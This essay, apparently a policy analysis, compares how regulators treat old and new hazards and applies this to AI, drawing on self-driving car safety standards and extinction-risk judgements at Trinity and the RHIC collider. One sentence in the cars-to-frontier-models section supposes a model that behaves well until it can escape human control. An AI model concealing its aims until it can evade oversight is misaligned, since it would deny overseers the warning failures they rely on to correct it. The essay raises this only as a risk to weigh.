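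Other studies found smaller effects. Bushnell and Wolfram, in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examined the rule that an old plant loses its exemption after a major modification. They found some evidence that owners invested less in old plants to avoid triggering the rule, but no discernible effect on fuel efficiency or emissions. An earlier study of printing and paint factories found no significant link between exemptions and factory age. The bias probably does the most harm where newcomers have to pay a lot to comply, as with scrubbers.

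### Old chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and to hand over any safety data they had. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a review. Schmidt (2016) explains in *TSCA 2.0* that the EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only after showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which it often couldn't show without the tests.

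Even abundant evidence of harm wasn't always enough to sustain a ban. In 1989 the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't adequately considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. By 2011 the EPA had used the law to control just nine of the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market.

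Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines, may order tests directly and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must also make a safety finding on every new chemical before companies can sell it. Bergeson and Engler (2026) report in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that in nearly ten years the EPA finished evaluating only 15 existing chemicals and issued final rules for five, all of which face lawsuits. Its decisions on new chemicals fell from more than 700 a year to 185, partly because companies submitted fewer. The average review takes about 500 days, although the law allows 180. The EPA now restricts 85% of new chemicals, up from 24%.

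Bergeson and Engler work for a law firm that represents chemical companies, which want faster approvals. But the US Government Accountability Office's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) also found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both old and new chemicals. So far, a reform intended mainly to deal with old chemicals has done more to delay new ones. The law may change again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

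### Huber's argument

The best-known attack on this pattern is by Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observed that Congress usually has regulators set standards for old hazards but screen new ones before anyone may sell or use them. The two methods differ in several ways that favour the old:

| | Old hazards: standards | New hazards: screening |
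|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The regulator must show danger | The company must show safety |
| Who pays for the evidence | The regulator | The company |
| Effect of delay | The company saves money | The company loses money |
| Cost of complying | Usually limits how strict the rule is | Rarely matters |
| Examples | Cars, coal, existing chemicals | Aircraft, nuclear plants, new pesticides |

For example, OSHA set a standard for cotton dust that was expected to leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. A company with a new pesticide, on the other hand, might have to spend $20 million on tests. If it expects to earn only $19 million from the pesticide, it won't apply for approval, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe.

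Huber thought Congress preferred this arrangement because keeping out a new risk seems cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Companies and customers complain when they lose a product they're used to, but few people miss one that never went on sale, even if it would have saved lives.

The argument also holds that most new products replace old ones, so keeping out a new product raises total risk if the old one is more dangerous. The FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no legal power to consider that exploding glass bottles of fizzy drinks had been injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber made the same complaint about strict nuclear power rules, which favoured coal. He wanted a single regulator for each group of competing products, to compare each new product with whatever it would replace.

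The argument is a good one for bottles, but Huber went further and asserted that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, with little evidence beyond a few examples. Aircraft are on his list of screened products, and flying became far safer than driving, so screening doesn't always hold safety back. He also dismissed people who said that some risks can't be measured, on the grounds that nobody can rationally control what they can't measure. But aviation regulators do this when they require that no single failure, however improbable, be catastrophic.

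### Applying it to AI

Several writers make a similar case against special rules for AI. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, calls for technological neutrality, under which a task would have one safety standard "irrespective of whether silicon or biological neurons are used". A drug that AI helped to discover already has to pass the same clinical trials as any other, so Williamson sees no need for separate AI safety rules. He also points out that delay can kill, citing a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17%.

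A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that holding back AI can itself do harm by delaying life-saving inventions. It adds that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection can deal with much of the possible damage. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas argues that errors in ordinary software have done far more damage than AI, yet hardly anyone campaigns to regulate software in general. He thinks governments should regulate particular harms instead of whole technologies, just as they outlaw stabbing people but not making knives.

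The argument is most convincing when an AI system would take over a task that people already do badly. Suppose doctors miss a certain cancer in 10 of every 100 patients who have it, and an AI system misses 5. A regulator who won't approve the system until it misses only 1 is leaving patients with the doctors in the meantime. Five in every hundred will have a cancer that the system would have caught, and they'll probably never know. (Self-driving cars raise the same issue.)

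The argument can also be extended to frontier models, because better models may speed up medical research in general. If a new model would eventually prevent 1% of the world's deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. The people who would die from the delay have as strong a claim to protection as anyone whom AI might harm.

### How far the argument reaches

One reply is that a stricter rule for new things can be rational, because safety is usually cheapest to add at the design stage. Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, lists efficiency among the reasons such rules have long appealed to policymakers. If a scrubber costs twice as much to add to an old boiler as to build into a new one, a government that wants the most clean air for its money should demand more of new boilers. AI may be an extreme case, because once a developer has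 published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it to add a safeguard. This reply justifies some difference in strictness, but not an exemption that lasts for decades. It also assumes developers know which safeguards to build in, and for the most dangerous kinds of failure they often don't.

Another reply is that people know roughly how much harm an old hazard does. Coal pollution kills many people, but the toll doesn't grow a thousandfold from one year to the next, and governments can measure it and respond. Huber was sceptical of this explanation because regulators lacked good information even about asbestos. That's a fair point about the exact toll, but decades of experience with asbestos show that it won't kill everyone, and there is no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people.

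The same problem weakens Arkoudas's 2024 comparison of AI with ordinary software, because the comparison relies on the damage done so far. Anthropic's Mythos has since shown how well AI can exploit flawed software, so the dangers of AI and of bad code are no longer separate.

The most important reply to the charge of bias is that it holds only when the new thing displaces something riskier, the same condition that limited the lesson from coal and nuclear power. Huber accepted this limit, at least in his proposals for reform, which called for equal treatment where a new product "promises to substitute for an old product or process". An AI system that reads scans replaces a fallible doctor. But if a frontier model gives people a new way to cause human extinction, it doesn't replace an older and likelier way, so it adds to the total risk.

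Supporters of rapid development could answer that AI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics. AI would then displace an existing hazard, but they would need to show that it reduces the total risk of extinction. Saving lives in other ways wouldn't show that, though it still counts. Measured by expected deaths, a month's delay that led to 50,000 deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000.

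Some opponents of AI regulation accept part of this. James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises rules that governments adopt before they understand the problem. Yet Broughel also writes in *Rules for Robots* that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than the risks AI already poses. So the charge of bias can be right about rules for medical software but have very little bearing on limits on catastrophic risk.

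Finally, governments can correct a bias by tightening the old rule instead of loosening the new one. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) simulates both changes using a model of American power plants. Ending the exemption for old boilers in 1985 would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% within ten years. Weakening the standard for new boilers would have led companies to build more of them, as critics of the bias would predict, but emissions would still have risen because the extra boilers would have burned coal instead of cleaner oil or gas. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* likewise argues that a strong environmentalist can still want the same rules for old and new plants.

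A 2006 European Union law requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and supply the safety data themselves, whether the chemical is old or new. Someone persuaded by Arkoudas could similarly ask for stricter rules on ordinary software. But the American experience since 2016 is a warning that a regulator may find it much easier to delay new products than to act against old ones.

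### Exemptions for older AI

The EU's AI Act also has grandfathering. Developers of general-purpose models had to start complying in August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The exemption is more generous for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. A system on the market before the high-risk rules take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

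Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment that came into force that July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The cut-off for the exemption moved too, giving developers at least 16 more months to release systems that may never have to comply. Like the owners of old boilers, developers also have an incentive to avoid thoroughly improving exempt systems, because doing so could end the exemption.

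The two-year grace period probably matters less for frontier models, because companies replace them within months rather than decades. The newest models are also usually the most capable, so the exempt ones tend to be less able to cause a catastrophe, whereas older power plants did more harm than newer ones.

Company policies that consider only marginal risk may be a bigger problem, because they use existing models as the baseline for new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 calls for stopping development, its strictest response, only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, that condition can't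 apply to a second model with the same ability. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

These policies make some sense, because if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, holding back another one protects hardly anybody. Huber recommended a similar comparison, but had in mind products that replace each other. A new sweetener required to be safer than saccharin can only reduce the risk to people who switch. A new AI model may add to the risk from existing ones, and if companies are allowed to make each model slightly more dangerous than the last, the baseline rises with every release.

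Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000, and each release may increase it by a tenth. No single release looks reckless, but after 25 of them the risk is more than 1 in 100 a year. At one release every two months, that would take about four years.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. For example, companies could compare every model with what people could do using the tools of 2023, so that small increases would add up until they reached the limit. But a careful company might then have to hold back its model while a competitor kept selling a more dangerous one. To avoid that, a regulator would need the power to restrict models already on the market, a power the EPA lacked over old chemicals.

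## Self-driving cars and catastrophic risk from frontier models

Regulators of self-driving cars can compare every new car with human drivers, a fixed baseline that AI companies lack. Most ask that a car drive at least as well as a good driver, knowing that it will sometimes kill people. Advocates of leniency can reasonably ask why a frontier model that does more good than harm should have to meet a far stricter standard.

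### Standards for driverless cars

The main standards differ in wording and in legal force. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| | Required safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport; one death per 10 million hours as an indicative figure | In force since 2022 |
| Britain | At least equal to careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Act of 2024; detailed principles still in draft |
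| Germany | Less harm overall than human driving (a "positive risk balance") | Advice from an official ethics commission, 2017 |
| UN | At least equal to a competent and careful driver | Approved in June 2026; countries may object until late January 2027 |
| United States | No federal standard for driving ability | Tests in preparation |

Under the European Union's 2022 rules, each manufacturer must set its own target, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful drivers. The figure of one death per 10 million hours appears only in a footnote, as an example. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

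The faster the cars go, the stricter the EU's figure is. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, cars cover 300 million miles in 10 million hours, and American drivers would kill three or four people over that distance. The EU's figure is therefore three to four times as strict as the average for American driving. European driving is safer, so the gap there is smaller.

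The EU also limits manufacturers using its special scheme for driverless vehicles to registering 1,500 of each type a year, although the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap for cars that park themselves. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day and just met the indicative figure, together they would kill about one person every two years. It would take five and a half years without a death to be 95% confident that they met the figure.

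Britain describes its safety standard for self-driving cars in words, as that of a "careful and competent" driver, instead of setting a number. In the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the 2024 act, ministers say such a driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. They decided against a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one that officials could measure, and partly because it would delay cars that they expect to save lives. They also propose judging cars on behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, which officials can test before a car has any crash record. The final principles should reach Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

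Germany's positive risk balance is weaker in one respect, because a car could pass by killing fewer motorists but more cyclists, as long as total deaths fell. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to any target that only matches today's accident rates, since the EU wants to halve road deaths during this decade.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for driverless cars in June 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests of driving ability instead, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the agency was still preparing its first request for comments in September. The American delegation voted for the UN's global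 rules, but they will have no legal force in the country unless NHTSA adopts them, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The UN rules also differ from Morrison's approach in that they rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

### How safe people want the cars to be

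Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people in China scenarios with different accident rates. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged ordinary ones, and the researchers compared the rates at which the two were equally accepted. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about a hundred times lower than the existing risk from traffic.

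Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and also found that people demanded very high, perhaps unrealistic, levels of safety from self-driving cars. They traced these demands to two biases. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better than humans, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they're five times as safe as the average driver will think that a car only three times as safe as average is more dangerous than driving themselves.

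But this isn't always a bias. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If we ignore the small share of miles driven drunk, sober drivers have a death rate about 30% below the average. A self-driving car 10% safer than average would then be nearly 30% more dangerous than a sober driver. A careful person may be sensible to refuse to ride in it, even if the country would be safer with drunk drivers in such cars.

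The results are weaker evidence of how long people would be willing to wait for safer cars. A question about whether someone accepts a given accident rate leaves out how many people will die in ordinary cars while engineers try to lower that rate.

### The crash record

The best evidence on actual safety comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. According to the UK government, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An 85% reduction makes the cars six or seven times as safe, which meets the tolerable level in the Chinese survey but not the stricter one.

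Serious crashes are rare, however, so the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is wide, running from roughly 40% to 99%. The cars could be anywhere from less than twice to a hundred times as safe as human drivers. By September 2025 Waymo had logged 127 million miles and put the reduction at about 90%. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury. Both studies used Waymo's data, so neither is fully independent of the company.

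Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers would cause only one or two in 127 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about its competitors. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating another company, Avride, after crashes in Texas that raised doubts about how its cars change lanes and respond to obstacles.

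### The case for releasing imperfect cars

Kalra also made the best-known argument for releasing driverless cars early. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, she and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They simulated 500 possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over several decades, early release almost always saved more lives, and in some futures it saved hundreds of thousands.

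Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year. If, for example, cars that were 10% safer took over half of all driving, they would save 2,000 people a year. Waiting ten years for a much better car would mean 20,000 more deaths, with no benefit if the better car would have arrived just as soon anyway. Waiting would lead to even more deaths if engineers could improve the cars faster once they were on the road.

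The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The cars replace typical drivers. If they mainly replace careful ones, a car 10% safer than average could increase deaths.
- People don't travel much further. A car that is 10% safer per mile saves nobody if its owner drives 12% more.
- Early crashes don't cause a backlash that delays the better cars.
- Regulators can correct a mistake before it does too much harm.

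Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, add that advocates of driverless cars distract from other ways of saving lives. Minnesota, for example, cut road deaths by 40% in ten years with safer road design and related measures. Bailey and Erickson are right that such measures leave fewer lives for driverless cars to save, but a government can build roundabouts and allow driverless cars at the same time. Their objection would defeat the RAND argument only if enthusiasm for the cars stopped governments from taking the other measures.

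The last assumption matters most for AI. Suppose regulators are wrong, and the self-driving cars that take over half of all driving are 10% more dangerous than human drivers. The cars would kill an extra 2,000 people a year. Regulators could detect this, because an annual toll of 40,000 varies by only a few hundred by chance. If they withdrew the cars after two years, the mistake would have killed 4,000 people. In general, the total number of extra deaths is the number per year multiplied by the number of years before someone corrects the mistake.

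### Is the average human the right benchmark?

Khlaaf and Myers West think regulators should treat AI like other safety-critical technology, whatever job it does, rather than compare it with people, because its failures are so unlike theirs. Engineers never set a reactor's risk threshold by asking how well a worker would do the same job, since no worker could. Now that AI is taking over human work, some people want to use average human performance as the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite research on self-driving cars that criticises using misleading human comparisons to excuse unreliable systems.

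Waymo's mistakes give this argument some support. Its cars have driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A good average safety record could hide a serious danger to children getting off a bus. The safety charity RoSPA similarly warns in its advice to the British government that overall comparisons can mask important differences.

A count of deaths already includes those that self-driving cars cause in ways no human driver would. If a fleet's total death rate per mile is one-fifth that of human drivers, more people will die if humans keep driving. Regulators who borrowed a threshold from another industry could ban the safer option. When a machine replaces a person, the person's record shows what will happen if regulators reject the machine, and it would be odd for them to ignore it. They can still test separately how the cars behave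 around school buses, as Britain's and NHTSA's focus on particular behaviours would allow.

This answer works only for failures that happen often enough to be counted. A hundred million safe miles are little evidence about whether a hacker could take control of every car at once. For that risk, the EU requires manufacturers to meet a separate UN regulation on cyber security rather than relying on the comparison with human drivers. So average human performance is a useful benchmark for ordinary crashes, but Khlaaf and Myers West are right about rare failures that could affect a whole fleet.

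### From cars to frontier models

Much of the harm that frontier models do resembles ordinary car crashes. A model gives somebody bad medical advice or writes faulty code, and the developer finds out and fixes the problem. The RAND argument applies well to such harms. Releasing a model that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and then improving it, will often be better than waiting for a nearly perfect one. Catastrophic risk differs from car crashes in at least five ways.

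**Independence of failures.** Human drivers mostly crash separately, so their mistakes average out. Driverless cars share software and therefore faults, which is why Waymo had to recall thousands of cars over the construction zones. When a blackout in San Francisco darkened the traffic signals, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, according to Smart Cities Dive. But a shared fault in driverless cars hurts only people near the cars. Copies of a frontier model also share their faults, and a model that helps somebody make a dangerous virus can harm people far from where it is used.

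NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and it has used the reports to investigate faults before they killed many people. AI developers can likewise learn from minor failures if the major ones are of the same kind. But a model that behaved well until it had the chance to escape human control might produce no minor failures to learn from.

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with a measurable baseline, the number of people human drivers kill per mile, but there is no such record for extinction. A regulator could instead compare a world with a frontier model to a world without it, but would have to forecast both.

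**Who bears the risk.** Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, but they already face human drivers, and a safer car reduces the danger to them. EU rules also forbid self-driving cars from prioritizing their passengers' lives over those of people outside. An AI catastrophe would reach everyone, including people who did not benefit from the model.

Waymo suspended freeway driving after its cars made errors in construction zones. An AI developer can withdraw a model just as quickly if it runs only on the company's own computers, but withdrawing the model would not stop a virus that someone had made with its help and that was already spreading.

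These differences also limit what AI companies can borrow from how regulators introduce new cars. Williamson's article for CEPA suggests that a driverless car, like a new driver, could have a licence restricting when and where it may drive until it has proved itself. The EU's cap of 1,500 cars works similarly. Releasing a model to a small group first also limits any harm that grows with the number of users, but it protects much less against a catastrophe that one user or one copy of the model is enough to cause.

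The RAND comparison adds up deaths over decades, so lives saved later can outweigh lives lost at the start. Extinction would leave no later years in which to save anyone, and regulators couldn't limit the harm by noticing the mistake quickly. The main reason to release an imperfect car early is that engineers will learn from it and improve it, which doesn't apply if the first serious failure causes extinction. Early release of a frontier model might still be right if its benefits were large and the risk of catastrophe was small enough, but the experience with cars doesn't show that those conditions hold.

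### Lenient about cars, strict about catastrophe

Someone can support robotaxis that are slightly safer than human drivers and also want a very low limit on the risk of extinction from AI, because both positions follow from wanting fewer people to die and taking special care with irreversible mistakes. To be consistent, they should also be strict about cars where cars could cause a disaster, for example through a hacked update to a million vehicles, and fairly lenient about a medical chatbot whose worst failures are limited and correctable.

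It is harder to defend the reverse position, which is to insist that driverless cars be a hundred times safer than human drivers while accepting a substantial risk of catastrophe from frontier models. People who think the catastrophe is practically impossible can hold this position consistently, but they disagree with the strict side about the size of the risk, not about how much to tolerate. People who accept the risk because AI could cure diseases should also count the lives that driverless cars would save even if they fell short of that standard. Uncertainty about a risk is not evidence that it is small, so it is not enough to reply that crashes have real victims while extinction is speculative.

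American policy is becoming stricter about driverless cars than about frontier models. NHTSA plans to make driverless cars pass tests of their competence, and the US Department of Transportation promises the first such standards, while developers of frontier models may choose whether to show their models to the government before release. Officials can defend this difference if they think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, but those who take the risk seriously would need some other reason for it.

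## The Trinity test and particle colliders: judging a small chance of extinction

Regulators of cars, medicines and reactors have not had to decide how small a chance of killing everyone is small enough. Physicists have faced that question at least twice, first before the Trinity atomic bomb test of July 1945 and again around 2000, when new particle colliders were about to start. Both times, scientists connected with the project did most of the judging.

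### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, asked whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in an interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

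Compton gave his own account to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Buck, he had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk at all.

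Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the figure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report on the analysis, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946, a year after the test, gives no numerical probability. It found that the hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than burning nitrogen could produce it, even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. At the most dangerous temperature, the air would lose energy only about 1.6 times as fast as the nitrogen produced it, but no bomb then under consideration could have got the air that hot, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment published by Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. The report still allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work.

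When Adrian Kent asked about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had been blunter in a letter from the 1970s, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe also believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton, but Kent doubts this because Compton apparently never corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives.

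Later calculations supported Bethe on the physics. Batzel (1975) reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had simulated an enormous explosion in air, assuming that nuclei react far more readily than they really do. The reaction died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

The figure of three in a million is therefore useless as a measure of the risk at Trinity. It may still be evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted, but he would have accepted it in secret, during a war, on behalf of people who did not know that anyone was considering it.

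### The Brookhaven dispute

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned another possibility, that RHIC might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the newspapers were still interested.

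A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable, negatively charged lumps of it were possible, and RHIC could make them. A lump would then have to survive long enough to slow almost to a stop and start absorbing ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

Johnson (2016) points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that Wilczek was one of the four physicists Brookhaven asked to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. A second team, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), found in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

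Both teams also offered evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions made killer strangelets, the Moon would probably have gone by now, and astronomers would see more exploding stars. The teams used this to calculate upper bounds on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years of operation. Multiplying each bound by the 6 billion people then alive gives the expected deaths if the risk were as high as the bound:

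| Source of the bound | Highest probability over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven team, Moon, favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's team, exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven team, Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven team, Moon, cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The Brookhaven figures come from the team's revised report. In the original, the most cautious bound was 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and the team said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

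Kent has a guess about how such good physicists came to write that. By the team's estimate, if RHIC were certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 on the Moon, which could hardly have survived. But if RHIC had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, but it is poor evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

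Dar's team made a similar slip when it wrote that, under its main bound, RHIC was safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team withdrew its reassuring language about the bounds, said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and now rested its case on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent (2000), *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the revised report also conceded that strangelets with particular unlucky properties could invalidate all the bounds from astronomy. Kent thought the revision was adequate scientifically but not politically. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiment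 partly because of the original report. Brookhaven apparently never sought approval again, and its website still directed readers to the original in 2003.

### Bounds and estimates

The figures in the table are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A bound of 2 in 100 million means that if the risk were higher, astronomers would probably have noticed something. The true risk could be far lower, and if current physics is right, it is zero. Likewise, a vaccine trial in which nobody is harmed gives only an upper bound on the vaccine's risk.

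The figure of 120 deaths is therefore an upper bound, not an estimate of how many people RHIC was expected to kill. Kent argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance by itself should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound. Anyone who wouldn't be willing needs a further argument, such as the theoretical case against strangelets. Kent did not dispute that case, and left open whether it was enough.

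### Kent's limit

To decide what bound would be low enough, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* turns to the limits that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had set for nuclear waste sites. The argument goes as follows:

1. The Board wanted operators to go on reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as a representative number.
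2. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing five people is 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> expected deaths a year.
3. For a catastrophe that kills all 6 billion people to cause no more expected deaths than that, its probability must satisfy

p ≤ (5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>) / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>-15</sup> a year

4. Kent treats expected deaths as the least weight a catastrophe could deserve, so the limit should be well below 10<sup>-15</sup>.
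5. Extinction also prevents future lives. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time, for 100 years each, over the next billion years, the loss is 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>2</sup>, or 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is 10 million times the present population in round numbers, and it lowers the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year.

A yearly risk of 10<sup>-15</sup> means one extinction in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. The main bound from Dar's team, spread over ten years, gives a yearly limit 2 million times higher.

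The arithmetic is correct, but the first step reads more into the Board's rule than it states. The Board's figures limit individual risk, and everyone's individual risk from extinction equals the probability of extinction. As written, the rule would therefore allow a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, a billion times more than Kent does. He gets the stricter figure by assuming that the Board cared about expected deaths and would have wanted them kept equally low for the whole world. That is a reasonable aim, but not established policy. The choice of five deaths matters less. The exposed group could number a few hundred, but using 300 deaths would loosen the limit only sixtyfold.

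The step about future lives is also disputable. Kent notes that the Board wanted to protect future people at least as well as people today. But a rule against poisoning our descendants doesn't settle how bad it would be if they never existed, and Kent admits it is hard to say who would suffer that loss.

Kent has a simpler argument that doesn't rely on the Board. If everyone knew that RHIC would kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, and do no other harm, no government would have approved it, whatever it might teach us about physics. Kent guesses that most people would set the limit at ten deaths or fewer. Ten deaths among 6 billion people corresponds to a risk of about 1.7 in a billion over the whole experiment. Per year, that limit is about 170,000 times looser than 10<sup>-15</sup>, but the main bound from Dar's team is still twelve times as high as the limit.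 This seems to me the better argument, because it depends directly on what people would accept in return for the experiment's benefits.

### Objections to the limit

Álvaro De Rújula, a member of Dar's team who led a safety panel at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that risk analysts ordinarily treat a small chance of a large loss this way.

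A stronger objection is that the limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> ignores benefits. RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved a great many lives, and the chance of that, though small, could easily have been greater than 10<sup>-15</sup>. Kent partly accepts this objection. But physicists who relied on it would have to tell the public that the benefits justified a risk to everyone, whereas they had said the risk was negligible.

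The limit might also forbid much ordinary research. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could hardly prove that its chance of starting a pandemic that kills everyone is below 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. Kent calls such worries defeatism, and argues that Brookhaven could have tightened its bounds a great deal with more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. He would reconsider if someone showed that nobody could apply the policy consistently. The virus laboratory example suggests that someone could, at least for a limit as low as 10<sup>-15</sup>.

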